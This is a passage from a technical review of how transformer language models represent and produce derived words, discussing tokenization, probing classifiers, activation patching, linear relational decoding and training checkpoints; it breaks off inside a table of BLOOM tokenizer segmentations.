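A more serious problem is that the prefix alone may help predict whether a word is real. If the random draw made all prefixes equally likely, a rare prefix such as *demi-* would appear mostly in false words and a common one such as *un-* mostly in real words. A classifier could then do better than chance without using the base. The morphological segmentation would make this easier because it always presents the prefix as a separate token, while WordPiece often merges it with the letters that follow. Some of the .078 gap may therefore reflect how visible the prefix is. This is an inference from the design, and a classifier that saw only the prefix would test it. The DagoBERT study has no such control, but the same researchers used one a year later.

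### Sentiment and topic from a single word

In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, Hofmann and colleagues tested what BERT can tell from a derivative without a surrounding sentence. A classifier had to predict whether the derivative was positive or negative, or which of two topics it belonged to. The title refers to BERT's segmentation of *superbizarre*, which attaches the *b* of *bizarre* to *super* and so creates an association with *superb*.

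Amazon reviews supplied 239,727 words for the sentiment task. ArXiv, the public archive of scientific papers, supplied 97,410 words from physics and computer science. Reddit supplied 85,362 words from entertainment forums, such as those on films and games, and discussion forums, such as those on politics and science.

The researchers labelled each word automatically from the texts containing it. They calculated what share of these texts came from one side, such as reviews with four or five stars, then ranked the words by this share and kept the top and bottom thirds. *Applausive* counts as positive because it occurred mainly in favourable reviews. This method can label hundreds of thousands of words without manual work, but it is noisy, because a neutral word can easily end up in a set of negative reviews.

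The main comparison is between ordinary BERT and DelBERT, the same model with a morphological segmentation. The two share a token vocabulary and differ only in how they split words. Hofmann and colleagues averaged the output vectors of a word's tokens, passed the result to a two-layer classifier and fine-tuned the whole network. They also trained two reduced models. One received the base, with one random vector replacing every prefix and another replacing every suffix. The other received only the affixes.

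The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a classifier's predictions for a class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class's members that it identifies). Guessing would give about .5.

| Model | Amazon (sentiment) | ArXiv (topic) | Reddit (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelBERT, morphological | .639 | .723 | .701 |
| BERT, WordPiece | .624 | .700 | .664 |
| Base only | .573 | .697 | .684 |
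| Affixes only | .539 | .603 | .596 |

DelBERT's advantage is small but consistent. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, and the standard deviation between runs is .003 or less for both models. The task is also hard for people, whose accuracy on 100 words from each dataset ranged from 71% on Amazon to 78% on ArXiv. Hofmann and colleagues treat these human accuracies as an upper bound, though each has a margin of error of eight or nine points because the samples are so small.

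On the two topic datasets, the model given only the base does about as well as BERT or better. On Reddit it is clearly better (.684 against .664), even though BERT receives the whole word. WordPiece seems to hurt BERT here mainly by destroying the base. The base *mosque* in *promosque* is a good clue to the topic, whatever a model has learned about *pro-*. The topic scores therefore mostly reflect how well a model recognises bases, and only the remaining difference between DelBERT and the base-only model (.026 on ArXiv and .017 on Reddit) reflects the contribution of affixes.

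Sentiment classification is more informative about derivation. The base-only model scores .066 below DelBERT, and affixes alone predict sentiment poorly. Sentiment depends on how the base and affix combine. For example, *un-* makes *amusing* negative but *biased* positive, so a classifier that had learned only that *un-* is negative would misclassify *unbiased*.

Morphological segmentation improves accuracy nearly twice as much for prefixes as for suffixes (.023 against .013). One reason is that WordPiece breaks up the base in about 90% of prefixed words, compared with half of suffixed ones. On the topic datasets, prefixes whose words WordPiece broke up more often gained more from morphological segmentation (R² = .304 for ArXiv and .270 for Reddit). This relationship was absent on Amazon (R² = .019), where the largest gains were for prefixes that can reverse a word's sentiment, such as *non-*,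 *anti-*, *mal-* and *pseudo-*.

The worst cases show how a bad cut misleads the model. These are among the words with the largest difference between the two models, so they are not typical:

| Word | WordPiece tokens | BERT's average probability for the right class | DelBERT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| overseasoned | overseas, ##oned | .219 | .956 |
| inkinetic | ink, ##ine, ##tic | .035 | .983 |
| promosque | promo, ##sque | .066 | .961 |
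| applausive | app, ##laus, ##ive | .029 | .847 |

However, DelBERT relies on a program with a list of English affixes to split *inkinetic* into *in-* and *kinetic*, and finding that split is part of understanding the word. The experiment shows that BERT can use the parts when given them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate Undesirable Properties*, Hofmann, Schuetze and Pierrehumbert (2022) later tried to get the same benefit more simply, with a tokenization method that keeps a model's standard vocabulary but tries to preserve the structure of words. The method improved text classification for BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet.

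*Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (2024) extends the comparison to a benchmark of words missing from the models' vocabularies. Its software covers over half a million English words and classifies a segmentation of a word like *jogging* as morphological (*jog* and *ing*) or "alien" (*j* and *ogging*). Models generalised worse from alien segmentations than from morphological ones, which agrees with the DelBERT result.

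### Stored meanings and computed meanings

Hofmann and colleagues explain their results with a theory from psycholinguistics. Some psychologists think people store the meanings of complex words, and others think people compute them from the words' parts. Dual-route theories allow both. Both processes run every time in a parallel version, while in a serial version people compute a meaning only when they fail to find a stored one.

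Older methods of representing words relied on either storage, with one vector for each whole word, or computation, with every vector built from smaller pieces. Hofmann and colleagues argue that models like BERT are serial dual-route systems, which retrieve the stored meaning of a familiar word like *mobilize* and compute a meaning only for an unfamiliar word like *templatize*. On their account, this computation works badly when the word's tokens are meaningless.

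If this account is right, segmentation should matter for rare words and much less for frequent ones. To test this, the researchers divided the words in each dataset into those that occurred at most 5 times, 6 to 500 times, and more than 500 times. DelBERT was more accurate than BERT in the two lower-frequency groups on all three datasets. Among the most frequent words, DelBERT had no advantage on ArXiv and Reddit, and BERT was slightly more accurate on Amazon. The researchers attribute the Amazon result to BERT having stored good representations of these words under its usual segmentation, which DelBERT can't retrieve because it splits the words differently.

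This is good evidence that BERT draws on both storage and computation, but much weaker evidence that it tries storage first. If both routes always ran and storage counted for more with familiar words, DelBERT would lose its advantage in the same way. BERT also has no obvious step at which a search could fail and computation begin, since every sequence of tokens passes through the same layers. The serial account is best read as a useful comparison, and Hofmann and colleagues themselves call it a conceptual interpretation.

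The well-formedness test in the DagoBERT study shows the opposite trend. With BERT frozen, the gap between the two segmentations grows from .062 on hapaxes to .090 in the top frequency bin. This need not contradict the dual-route account, because even the words in the top bin are probably too rare for BERT to have stored much about them. The higher bins also have far more training sentences (nearly ten times as many in the top bin as for hapaxes), and the hyphenated input may match spellings in BERT's pretraining data. But the result does mean that the predicted pattern appears only when the range of frequencies is wide enough.

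More recent work measures the two kinds of information directly. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that belong to more than one grammatical class, such as *walk*, which is both a noun and a verb. They split the average representation of word i in class c into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word contributes in every class, and β(c) is what the class contributes to every word. The remainder, γ(i, c), is specific to the combination, such as what is special about *walk* as a verb. If the model only added a word component to a class component, γ would be zero. In all six pretrained transformers tested, γ was nonzero and grew across the layers.

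The word-specific component γ can arise without anything irregular to store, so it is not necessarily the stored part. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class effects simply added up. Networks with non-linear units still developed a small γ, detectable in 45% of runs where about 5% would be expected by chance. The study did not look at derivatives, but the same method would work for them, with bases in place of words and affixes in place of classes. It would help show how far a model's representation of *unwearable* differs from the sum of the effects of its base and affixes.

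### Negation when the tokenizer breaks the affix

Affixes like *un-* and *-less* matter more than most because a model that misses one gets the opposite meaning. *Revisiting subword tokenization* tests whether models recognise negation when their tokenizers split the affix. The models had to decide whether a word contains negation, using a published list of 2,089 words with negative affixes and 2,055 counterparts without them, such as *unintended* and *intended*.

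They fine-tuned five smaller models on 80% of the list and tested them on the rest. They prompted three larger models with an explanation of the task and two worked examples.

| Model | Use | Words with the affix kept as a token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fine-tuned | 52% | .949 |
| RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 61% | .947 |
| GPT-2 | fine-tuned | 61% | .938 |
| XLNet | fine-tuned | 71% | .932 |
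| ALBERT | fine-tuned | 74% | .945 |
| LLaMA-2 (13 billion parameters) | prompted | 66% | .852 |
| GPT-4 | prompted | 67% | .943 |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | prompted | 75% | .924 |

BERT breaks the affix most often and has the highest score. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between keeping the affix intact and recognising negated words. This need not conflict with the DelBERT results, because the two studies used different kinds of words. The negation list consists largely of established words like *illogical*, which probably appeared many times in the models' training data. On the dual-route account, segmentation should matter little for such words.

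The scores of the fine-tuned models are weak evidence of what they learned in pretraining. Half the words on the list have a negative affix, and most of the other half are the same words without it, so a model can learn from the training examples that an initial *un*, *in* or *dis* usually means "yes". The study has no frozen models for comparison.

The prompted models are better evidence, since nobody trained them on the list. Without the worked examples, GPT-4 identified 78% of the negated words and correctly rejected 99% of the others. With the examples, it identified 89% of the negated words. Many of its 235 remaining errors depend on what counts as negation. About 42% involved a reversal of action or direction, as in *detach* or *descending*, and another 11% were mistakes in the list, such as the inclusion of *uncle*. Only 17% involved ordinary negations like *immortal*.

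The researchers then put a hyphen between affix and base, as in *un-intended*, so that the tokenizer would keep the affix whole. Recognition of negated words rose from .890 to .916 for GPT-4, from .855 to .948 for Flan-T5 and from .767 to .956 for LLaMA-2. These gains may reflect better segmentation, but the hyphen also marks the word as having an affix. The comparison covers only negated words, so a model that answered "yes" to every hyphenated word would score 1.

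To prevent the models from relying on familiar words, the researchers attached 40 negative and 40 other affixes to 11 invented adjectives, producing items like *dis-roagly* and *auto-roagly*. All three models were nearly perfect on the other affixes but recognised far fewer of the negative ones (.434 for GPT-4, .575 for LLaMA-2 and .627 for Flan-T5). Much of their earlier success therefore probably depended on familiar words.

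That is probably part of the explanation, but the two lists are not comparable. The invented words give every affix equal weight, while common prefixes like *un-* presumably dominate the list of real words. Most of the errors involved affixes that are negative only in some words, such as *a-*, *para-* and *re-*. A person might not call *para-roagly* negative either. Results for *un-* and *dis-* alone would be a much better test of whether the models have learned a general pattern.

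The researchers also tested Flan-T5 on 330 words that have no negative meaning but begin or end with a token identical to a negative affix. It classified 96% of them correctly, so it does not just react to the token. However, it tended to fail on words like *unidirectional*, where its tokenizer produces the token *un*.

Recognising a negative word is also easier than using it to answer questions. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) tested models on questions about passages that contain negation. A fine-tuned RoBERTa answered 51.3% correctly when an affix carried the negation and 57.2% when a single word like *not* did. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, prompted without examples, scored 56.4% and 60.5%. Two weaker models, BERT and a smaller Llama, showed almost no difference. The two types of negation appeared in different passages, so the affix may not be the only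 cause of the gap. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

### What the classifier itself may learn

The standard objection to trained classifiers is that they may memorise their examples. The usual check is selectivity, the drop in accuracy when the labels are random.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how large this problem can be. They trained classifiers to tag words with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence.

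| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three classifiers are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one is nearly as accurate when the labels are random. Control tasks can also change a conclusion about the model. Tagging was slightly more accurate from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scores well because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

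None of the derivation studies described here has a control task. Their protection against the objection varies:

| Experiment | Model weights | Training and test items |
|---|---|---|
| DagoBERT well-formedness | frozen, then fine-tuned | different bases, same prefixes |
| DelBERT, sentiment and topic | fine-tuned | different words, but bases and affixes can recur |
| Affixal negation, smaller models | fine-tuned | different words, but affixes recur |
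| Affixal negation, larger models | unchanged | no training, two examples in the prompt |

Researchers have done better with inflection. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on 25 frozen models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, and gave each word form a random label as a control. Selectivity for inflectional features such as tense and number was between .4 and .6. The classifiers also identified a word's dictionary form with an accuracy of .8 to 1.0 in the early layers of the English models, but selectivity was close to zero. Without the control, both results would have looked like equally strong evidence of linguistic structure.

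The usual control task would add little to the well-formedness test. Hewitt and Liang point out that a classifier can solve a control task only for words it saw in training, and here no test base occurs in training. The .669 for frozen BERT could still come partly from what the classifier learned about each prefix. Holding out some prefixes as well as bases would test whether it does.

The DelBERT experiment needs a control for bases shared between the training and test sets. If *antirussian* is in the training set, the model can learn to associate *russian* with the discussion forums and use this to classify *prorussian* in the test set. A suitable control would assign each base a random label and measure how well the model predicts the labels of new words with the same base.

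Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike language, because a word such as *love* always gets the same random tag, whereas in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74% on random tags, which should make it unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels are easier to learn from some representations than from others, so success on the control task doesn't depend only on the classifier. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still presents selectivity as the check on high accuracy.

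Fine-tuning creates a different problem that no control task of this kind can solve, since it changes the representations themselves. Comparing DelBERT with BERT does not avoid this problem, even though both models had the same pretraining and the same task examples, because a morphological segmentation also makes the examples more useful. It presents *russian* as the same token in *antirussian* and *prorussian*, so whatever the model learns from one word transfers easily to the other. Part of DelBERT's advantage could therefore arise even in a network with no pretraining. Running both segmentations on a frozen BERT, and on an untrained copy of the network, would show how much of the advantage depends on what BERT learned in pretraining.

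## Locating word formation inside the network and during training

To learn how a model gets from *happy* to *happiness*, which affix prediction and trained classifiers do not show, researchers examine the vectors that a transformer computes for each token. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers have looked for the layers that join subword tokens into words, for a single operation that turns many bases into derivatives, and for the stage of training at which this ability appears. Most of this work concerns words in general or inflection, so there is little evidence on derivation.

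### Reading a vector and changing it

If a researcher can compute *happiness* from a middle layer's vector for *happy*, the result is correlational evidence, like a trained classifier's success. The model may produce *happiness* without using the information in that vector.

Causal evidence requires an intervention, most commonly activation patching. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If the second answer moves towards the first, the copied output affects the answer. This locates a computation but does not show whether it relies on stored words, analogy or a rule.

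### How subword tokens become a word

A tokenizer may cut *unhappiness* into *un*, *h* and *appiness*, and the model then has to recover the word from the pieces. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that responded to *Libertarian* even though the tokenizer had cut it into *Libert* and *arian*.

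In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where a model combines a word's tokens, mainly in Llama2-7B, an open model with 32 layers. They took the vector of a word's last token from one layer and inserted it into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the whole word in up to 64% of cases. At least one layer worked for 77.4% of the words.

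Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" of whole words, larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, which it retrieves from its feedforward layers. But a model can repeat a word without having stored it. To repeat *unhappiness*, it would only need a vector that recorded the sequence *un*, *h*, *appiness*. Nonce derivatives such as *tegornability* would make a good comparison.

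Their intervention is stronger evidence. They took words that are normally one token and split them before the suffix (*eat* and *ing*). The suffix token's vector came to resemble the whole word's vector for 85% of the words. When they deleted the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the rate fell to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

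The suffixes were *-ing*, *-ion* and *-est*. Only *-ion* is clearly derivational, and the result pools all three. The test is also somewhat circular, since deleting the outputs that look like the answer naturally makes it harder to find. Another experiment, on country names, avoids this problem by measuring what the model does next. When Kaplan and colleagues split the names in two and asked for the capitals, Llama2-7B got 88% right. Random deletions reduced this to 74% and targeted ones to 41%.

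Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, locate the process more precisely. They also split single-token words, and measure success by the cosine similarity between the split and intact words' vectors near the end of the network. Some splits work much better than others. Llama2-7B recovers *poor* from *po* and *or* (.91), but not *error* from *err* and *or* (.48).

The words *poor* and *error* share their last token, *or*, so any difference between them at that position must come from the earlier token, through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at *or* from the *poor* run into the *error* run. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying it in Layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the other word. They then used pairs that share their first token, such as *folder*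 and *food*. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feedforward output in Layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the feedforward network combines it with the last one.

The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which makes the relative distance between tokens available to attention, took 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10.

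Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about whether the feedforward network looks words up. When Busigin and Pinter multiplied the network's Layer 1 output by a factor rising from 0 to 1, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from .78 to .95. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a jump, but adding a growing share of any vector, even one retrieved whole from memory, could also produce a smooth change. Kaplan and colleagues also describe a "soft" lexicon that builds each word from several stored vectors, so the two accounts may be more similar than they appear.

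One of Busigin and Pinter's examples suggests that splitting a word at its morpheme boundary does not always help. When *advanced* is split into *ad* and *vanced*, Llama2-7B predicts sensible continuations such as *technology*. When it is split at the real boundary, after *advance*, the model predicts *raft* and *iet*, as if the remaining *d* began a new word like *draft* or *diet*. A meaningful split evidently helps only if the model has learned to use the resulting pieces in that position. This is a single example, and the word is inflected rather than derived, but it is consistent with BERT's trouble with bases whose only token is word-initial.

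The larger limitation is that Busigin and Pinter's experiments use only words common enough to have their own token. The method needs the single-token version of a word as a reference, so it cannot show how a model assembles a new derivative like *templatize*.

### From happy to happiness with one matrix

If a model derived nouns in *-ness* by a general operation, that operation might be simple enough to write down. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to look for such operations, developed mainly with facts such as which instrument a musician plays. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) applied it to word formation in GPT-J and Llama-7b.

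Their word pairs come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova and colleagues built in 2016 to test arithmetic on word vectors. The Association for Computational Linguistics' reference page, *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, lists ten relations each for inflection, derivation, word meaning and encyclopedic facts, with 50 word pairs per relation. The derivational relations include *un-*, *over-*, *re-*, *-able*, *-er*, *-ment*, *-tion* and *-ness*.

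For *happy* and *happiness*, the method works like this:

1. Write prompts that pair adjectives with their nouns, each ending in an adjective whose noun is missing. Use eight adjectives for this step, and leave out *happy*.
2. For each adjective, record its vector s at an early or middle layer (3 to 9 in GPT-J) and the vector o at the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token.
3. Calculate how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
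4. Average the eight Jacobians to get one matrix, W.
5. Multiply the vector for *happy* by W, and use the model's own output layer to turn the result into a token.

In symbols, where F is the model's computation from s to o,

W = meanᵢ [∂F/∂s at sᵢ]

o(happiness) ≈ W s(happy)

For *happy*, the most probable token was *happiness*, followed by two forms of *happy*. Xia and Kalita also tested the version used by Hernandez and colleagues, which adds a constant vector b and a scaling factor β (set to 7 here):

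o ≈ βWs + b

The measure of success is faithfulness, the share of held-out words for which the approximation and the full model have the same most probable token. In GPT-J, the matrix alone reached 90% on 14 morphological relations, and the version with a constant reached 95%. On the other kinds of relation, they reached 40% and 61%. Results for Llama-7b were similar. Adding only a constant vector to s, as in word-vector arithmetic, could not reproduce the morphological relations. Xia and Kalita also tested eight other languages, but the only morphological relation they tested in those languages was the plural, which is inflection.

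The 90% pools inflection and derivation, and faithfulness counts only the first token of the answer. If GPT-J writes a noun as its base followed by *ness*, a matrix that just returns the base scores as a success. Xia and Kalita's appendix reports how often the top prediction, from one fixed layer, was the full form:

| Relation | Type | Full form | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun to plural | inflection | 42 | 0 | 0 |
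| verb to noun in *-tion* | derivation | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| adjective to noun in *-ness* | derivation | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The matrix produced the full plural every time, but the full *-ness* noun for only 7 of 48 adjectives, so *happiness* is one of the method's better results. The tokenizer may explain part of the difference, because a single prediction cannot contain a noun that takes two tokens. Either way, high faithfulness on *-ness* is weak evidence that the matrix attaches the suffix.

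Prefixes have the reverse problem. The correct answers for *un-* begin with only 7 different tokens, and those for *over-* with 4, compared with 47 for *-able*. An approximation can score well on *over-* by predicting the same first token for nearly every adjective, without predicting the rest of the word. The constant vector b is well suited to this, which may be why the prefix relations gained more from it than most other morphological relations.

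Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same weakness in factual relations. When they asked OLMo-3-7B which university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. They recommend scoring complete answers, which would help even more with derivation, because first-token scoring often leaves out the affix.

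### Whether the matrix is a rule

A single matrix that works for many bases looks like a rule, and Xia and Kalita tested theirs on words they had not used to build it. Those words were not new to GPT-J, though, since *happiness*, for example, almost certainly appeared many times in its training data.

The vector for *happy* may already contain *happiness* as a closely associated word. Rohweder and colleagues found some support for this idea in factual relations. They used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to measure how strongly a model associates a name with an answer before it is asked the question. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the strength of this association predicted how well the linear method would work (a rank correlation of .74), but in GPT-J the correlation was only .43. They suggest that the method succeeds mainly when the name already evokes the answer. They left out relations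 between words because the prompt doesn't suit words such as adjectives, so whether derivation follows the same pattern is an open question.

Even nonce bases would not distinguish a rule from analogy here, because a matrix can do either. Suppose that a network stores pairs of bases sⱼ and derivatives oⱼ in a matrix by adding up their products:

W = Σⱼ oⱼ sⱼᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by a new base s gives

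W s = Σⱼ (sⱼ · s) oⱼ

The product sⱼ · s measures how similar the new base is to a stored one, so the output is a blend of stored derivatives, weighted towards those with the most similar bases. This is analogy, although it takes the form of a single matrix that applies to every base. The algebra holds for any such matrix and is not a finding about GPT-J, but it means that success on held-out bases cannot settle the question.

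BATS also leaves out cases where rules and analogy lead to different predictions. Each relation has a fixed affix, so all the adjectives in the *-ness* set take *-ness*, and the matrix is never tested on the choice between *-ness* and *-ity*. A better test would be to build one matrix from adjectives that take either suffix and apply it to invented adjectives. This could show whether the predicted suffixes follow those of the nearest real words or depend only on the adjective's ending.

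Xia and Kalita did not test whether their matrices have a causal role. Hernandez and colleagues did this for their own relations by running the approximation backwards. To make the model give a different answer o′, they changed the input vector by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

using an approximate inverse. For example, they could edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would predict *guitar* as his instrument instead of *trumpet*. Relations with high faithfulness also tended to allow successful edits (R = .84 in GPT-J), and Xia and Kalita cite this link as a reason to expect the same for morphology. But the link was strong only when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and other settings for the best edits. When they chose them for the best faithfulness, as Xia and Kalita did, the agreement was much weaker.

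The equivalent for derivation would be to edit the vector for *happy* until the model writes *sadness* instead of *happiness*. If this worked, it would show that the model uses the edited part of the vector to identify the base. Researchers have to intervene on the suffix itself to learn how the model handles it.

### Patching a real affix into an invented word

The closest thing to such an experiment uses drug names. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real pharmaceutical affixes to invented stems, as in *dimicillin*, and asked models what each word meant. The models chose from the definition that the affix implies, definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the comparison words, such as *dimiglimto*, both parts were invented.

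Researchers ran each model on words like *dimicillin* and words like *dimiglimto*, then patched vectors from the first run into the second. The tests covered 168 cases with 56 affixes in two models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In roughly layers 2 to 10, patching the last token of the name made the affix's definition more probable. In later layers, the effect moved to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. In Meditron3, a medical version of Qwen, the definition's probability rose by up to .18 with patching at the end of the name (layer 4) and by up to .27 at the end of the prompt (layer 25). Patching in a real stem had a much weaker effect.

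Mo and colleagues also trained a method to find a single direction in OLMo's vectors that controls the answer. Around layers 7 to 10, changing the vector along this direction reversed the model's top choice in 45% of cases, while random directions had much weaker effects. However, each training pair contained two names with the same affix, one that the model had accepted as a drug and one that it had rejected. The direction may therefore represent whether a name looks genuine rather than what *-cillin* means.

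The patching results are still good causal evidence that an affix can change how a model interprets a word it has never seen, but they do not transfer directly to ordinary derivation. Naming authorities standardise many drug affixes so that each signals a class of drug, whereas ordinary affixes like *-er* have several meanings. The stem *ampi-* also has no everyday meaning for the affix to modify. Finally, the models were interpreting names rather than forming them.

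The models' errors hint that they draw analogies with particular words. Of 70 responses that treated an invented drug as real, about 79% contained information that belonged to a real drug, often because the model mistook the invented name for an alias or brand name. OLMo also attributed the mechanism of *naphazoline* to *antazoline*, another drug with the same ending. A rule linking the ending to a class of drugs would not supply these details alone, but a model could apply such a rule first and then fill in the details from a familiar drug.

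Mo and colleagues estimated how much OLMo's response to each real drug name depended on the affix and how much on the complete name. In the multiple-choice task, the more often a name appeared in the training text, the less the response depended on the affix (a correlation of −.21) and the more it depended on the complete name (.17). Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that OLMo relies on stored knowledge for familiar names and on the affix for rare ones, as dual-route theories predict.

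Researchers have gone further with inflection. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a small number of active features, to study how models represent singular and plural. Researchers could use the same method to look for a feature shared by *happiness*, *madness* and invented nouns in *-ness*.

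### When derivation appears in training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used them to follow morphology in Pythia, OLMo and GPT-2 models. At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect form. After "Smiles indicate", for example, *happiness* should be more probable than *happy*. They included the punctuation after the word so that the probability of *happy* would exclude longer phrases beginning with it.

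In Pythia, the probabilities of the correct forms began to rise before about 100 million tokens of training text and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By the end of training, the models assigned correct forms about 30 to 35 times the probability of incorrect ones. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models acquire morphology before meaning, because the words' vectors did not settle until after 100 billion tokens. But a vector can keep changing for reasons that have little to do with the word's meaning, so the evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence for when the models learned the forms.

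The timing result is almost entirely about inflection, because 30 of the 32 test items concern verb forms, plurals or pronouns, and only *sadness* and *happiness* are derivatives. The results for *happiness* are erratic across model sizes. Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters preferred it to *happy*, but those with 70 million, 160 million and 6.9 billion did not. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute the 6.9-billion model's failure to "U-shaped learning", in which performance gets worse before it recovers. But the test used only one sentence and one model of each size, so chance explains the failure equally well.

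Even a perfect score on these two items would reveal little about word formation. Both nouns are common enough for a model to have stored them, and the sentences only test whether it predicts a noun in the gap. Comparing *happiness* with *happity* would at least test the choice of suffix.

Mo and colleagues used OLMo's checkpoints to compare affixes with whole words. They selected 50 drugs that the finished model identifies by the affix and 50 that it identifies only by the complete name, then measured at each checkpoint how strongly each name favoured the right class of drug. The effect of the affix appeared earlier than knowledge of the complete names, possibly because *-cillin* occurs in many drug names and so appears more often in training than most of the individual names.

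This order does not show that generalisation comes before memorisation, since the model could have stored a few common names early and extended them by analogy. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could run a stricter test by finding where each derivative first occurs in training and checking whether an earlier checkpoint already gave it a higher probability than its competitors. If so, the model could not have been relying on a stored copy of the word.

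## Generating new prefixed and suffixed words from definitions

A GPT-style model can generate a whole derivative, whereas the affix-prediction experiments only required BERT to supply the affix. To generate *unlightfast*, the model has to produce *un-* and then spell *lightfast*. Lerner and Yvon (2025) argue in *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely* that the spelling is a serious obstacle because tokenizers usually represent a base differently after a prefix.

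### Two derivatives from each adjective

In their test, the model reads a definition and supplies the word. Each adjective appears in two items. "Not lightfast" should give *unlightfast*, and "In a lightfast manner" should give *lightfastly*. The French items use *in-* and *-ment*, so *démontable* gives *indémontable* and *démontablement*. Because the same adjectives take both affixes, differences in how rare the bases are cannot explain a difference between the prefix and suffix scores.

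The bases are 14,455 English and 2,313 French adjectives from a database built on Wiktionary. Another 29,177 English and 8,507 French bases are nonce adjectives from the UniPseudo generator, such as *orionful* and *géniable*. Lerner and Yvon removed bases whose spelling would change (*easy* gives *easily*) and French bases that would change the prefix (*in-* becomes *im-* before *p*). They used half of the remaining bases for prompt examples and half for testing.

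Every prompt starts with five solved examples, and an answer counts only if it matches the expected word exactly. There are three conditions:

- **Mixed examples:** Lerner and Yvon draw the five examples at random, so most prompts contain both prefixed and suffixed words.
- **Matching examples:** all five examples use the affix that the answer needs.
- **Matching examples with a space:** the examples separate affix and base, as in *un pluvial*, and the model has to write its answer in the same way.

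The models are BLOOM (46 languages, in four sizes), CroissantLLM (half English, half French) and Llama-2-7B (mostly English, with 0.16% French). All are base models, without the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. These are some of the scores, as the share of exact matches:

| Model and bases | Mixed: prefix | Mixed: suffix | Matching: prefix | Matching: suffix | With space: prefix | With space: suffix |
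|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M, French | .005 | .230 | .055 | .457 | .970 | .993 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, French | .262 | .560 | .655 | .746 | .995 | .996 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, English | .488 | .724 | .893 | .879 | .999 | .998 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, English nonce | .625 | .799 | .873 | .868 | .999 | .998 |
| CroissantLLM, French | .047 | .356 | .371 | .754 | .991 | .947 |
| Llama-2-7B, French | .549 | .565 | .889 | .717 | .994 | .990 |
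| Llama-2-7B, English | .715 | .812 | .949 | .879 | .990 | .999 |

With mixed examples, BLOOM-7.1B wrote 26.2% of the French prefixed words correctly and 56.0% of the suffixed ones. Accuracy was higher for suffixed words than for prefixed words in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

BLOOM-7.1B did about as well on nonce bases as on real ones, so memorized derivatives cannot explain much of this success. With mixed examples, it did better on English nonce bases than on real ones. One possible reason is that the answer key pairs every English base with *un-*. An adjective like *accurate* passes the spelling filters, but its only accepted answer would be *unaccurate*. Nonce adjectives have no established negative like *inaccurate* that the model might produce instead.

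### How a prefix changes the tokens of its base

BPE tokenizers of this kind mark the tokens that begin a word, shown here with an underscore. BLOOM's tokenizer produces these segmentations:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| pluvial | `_pluv`, `ial` |
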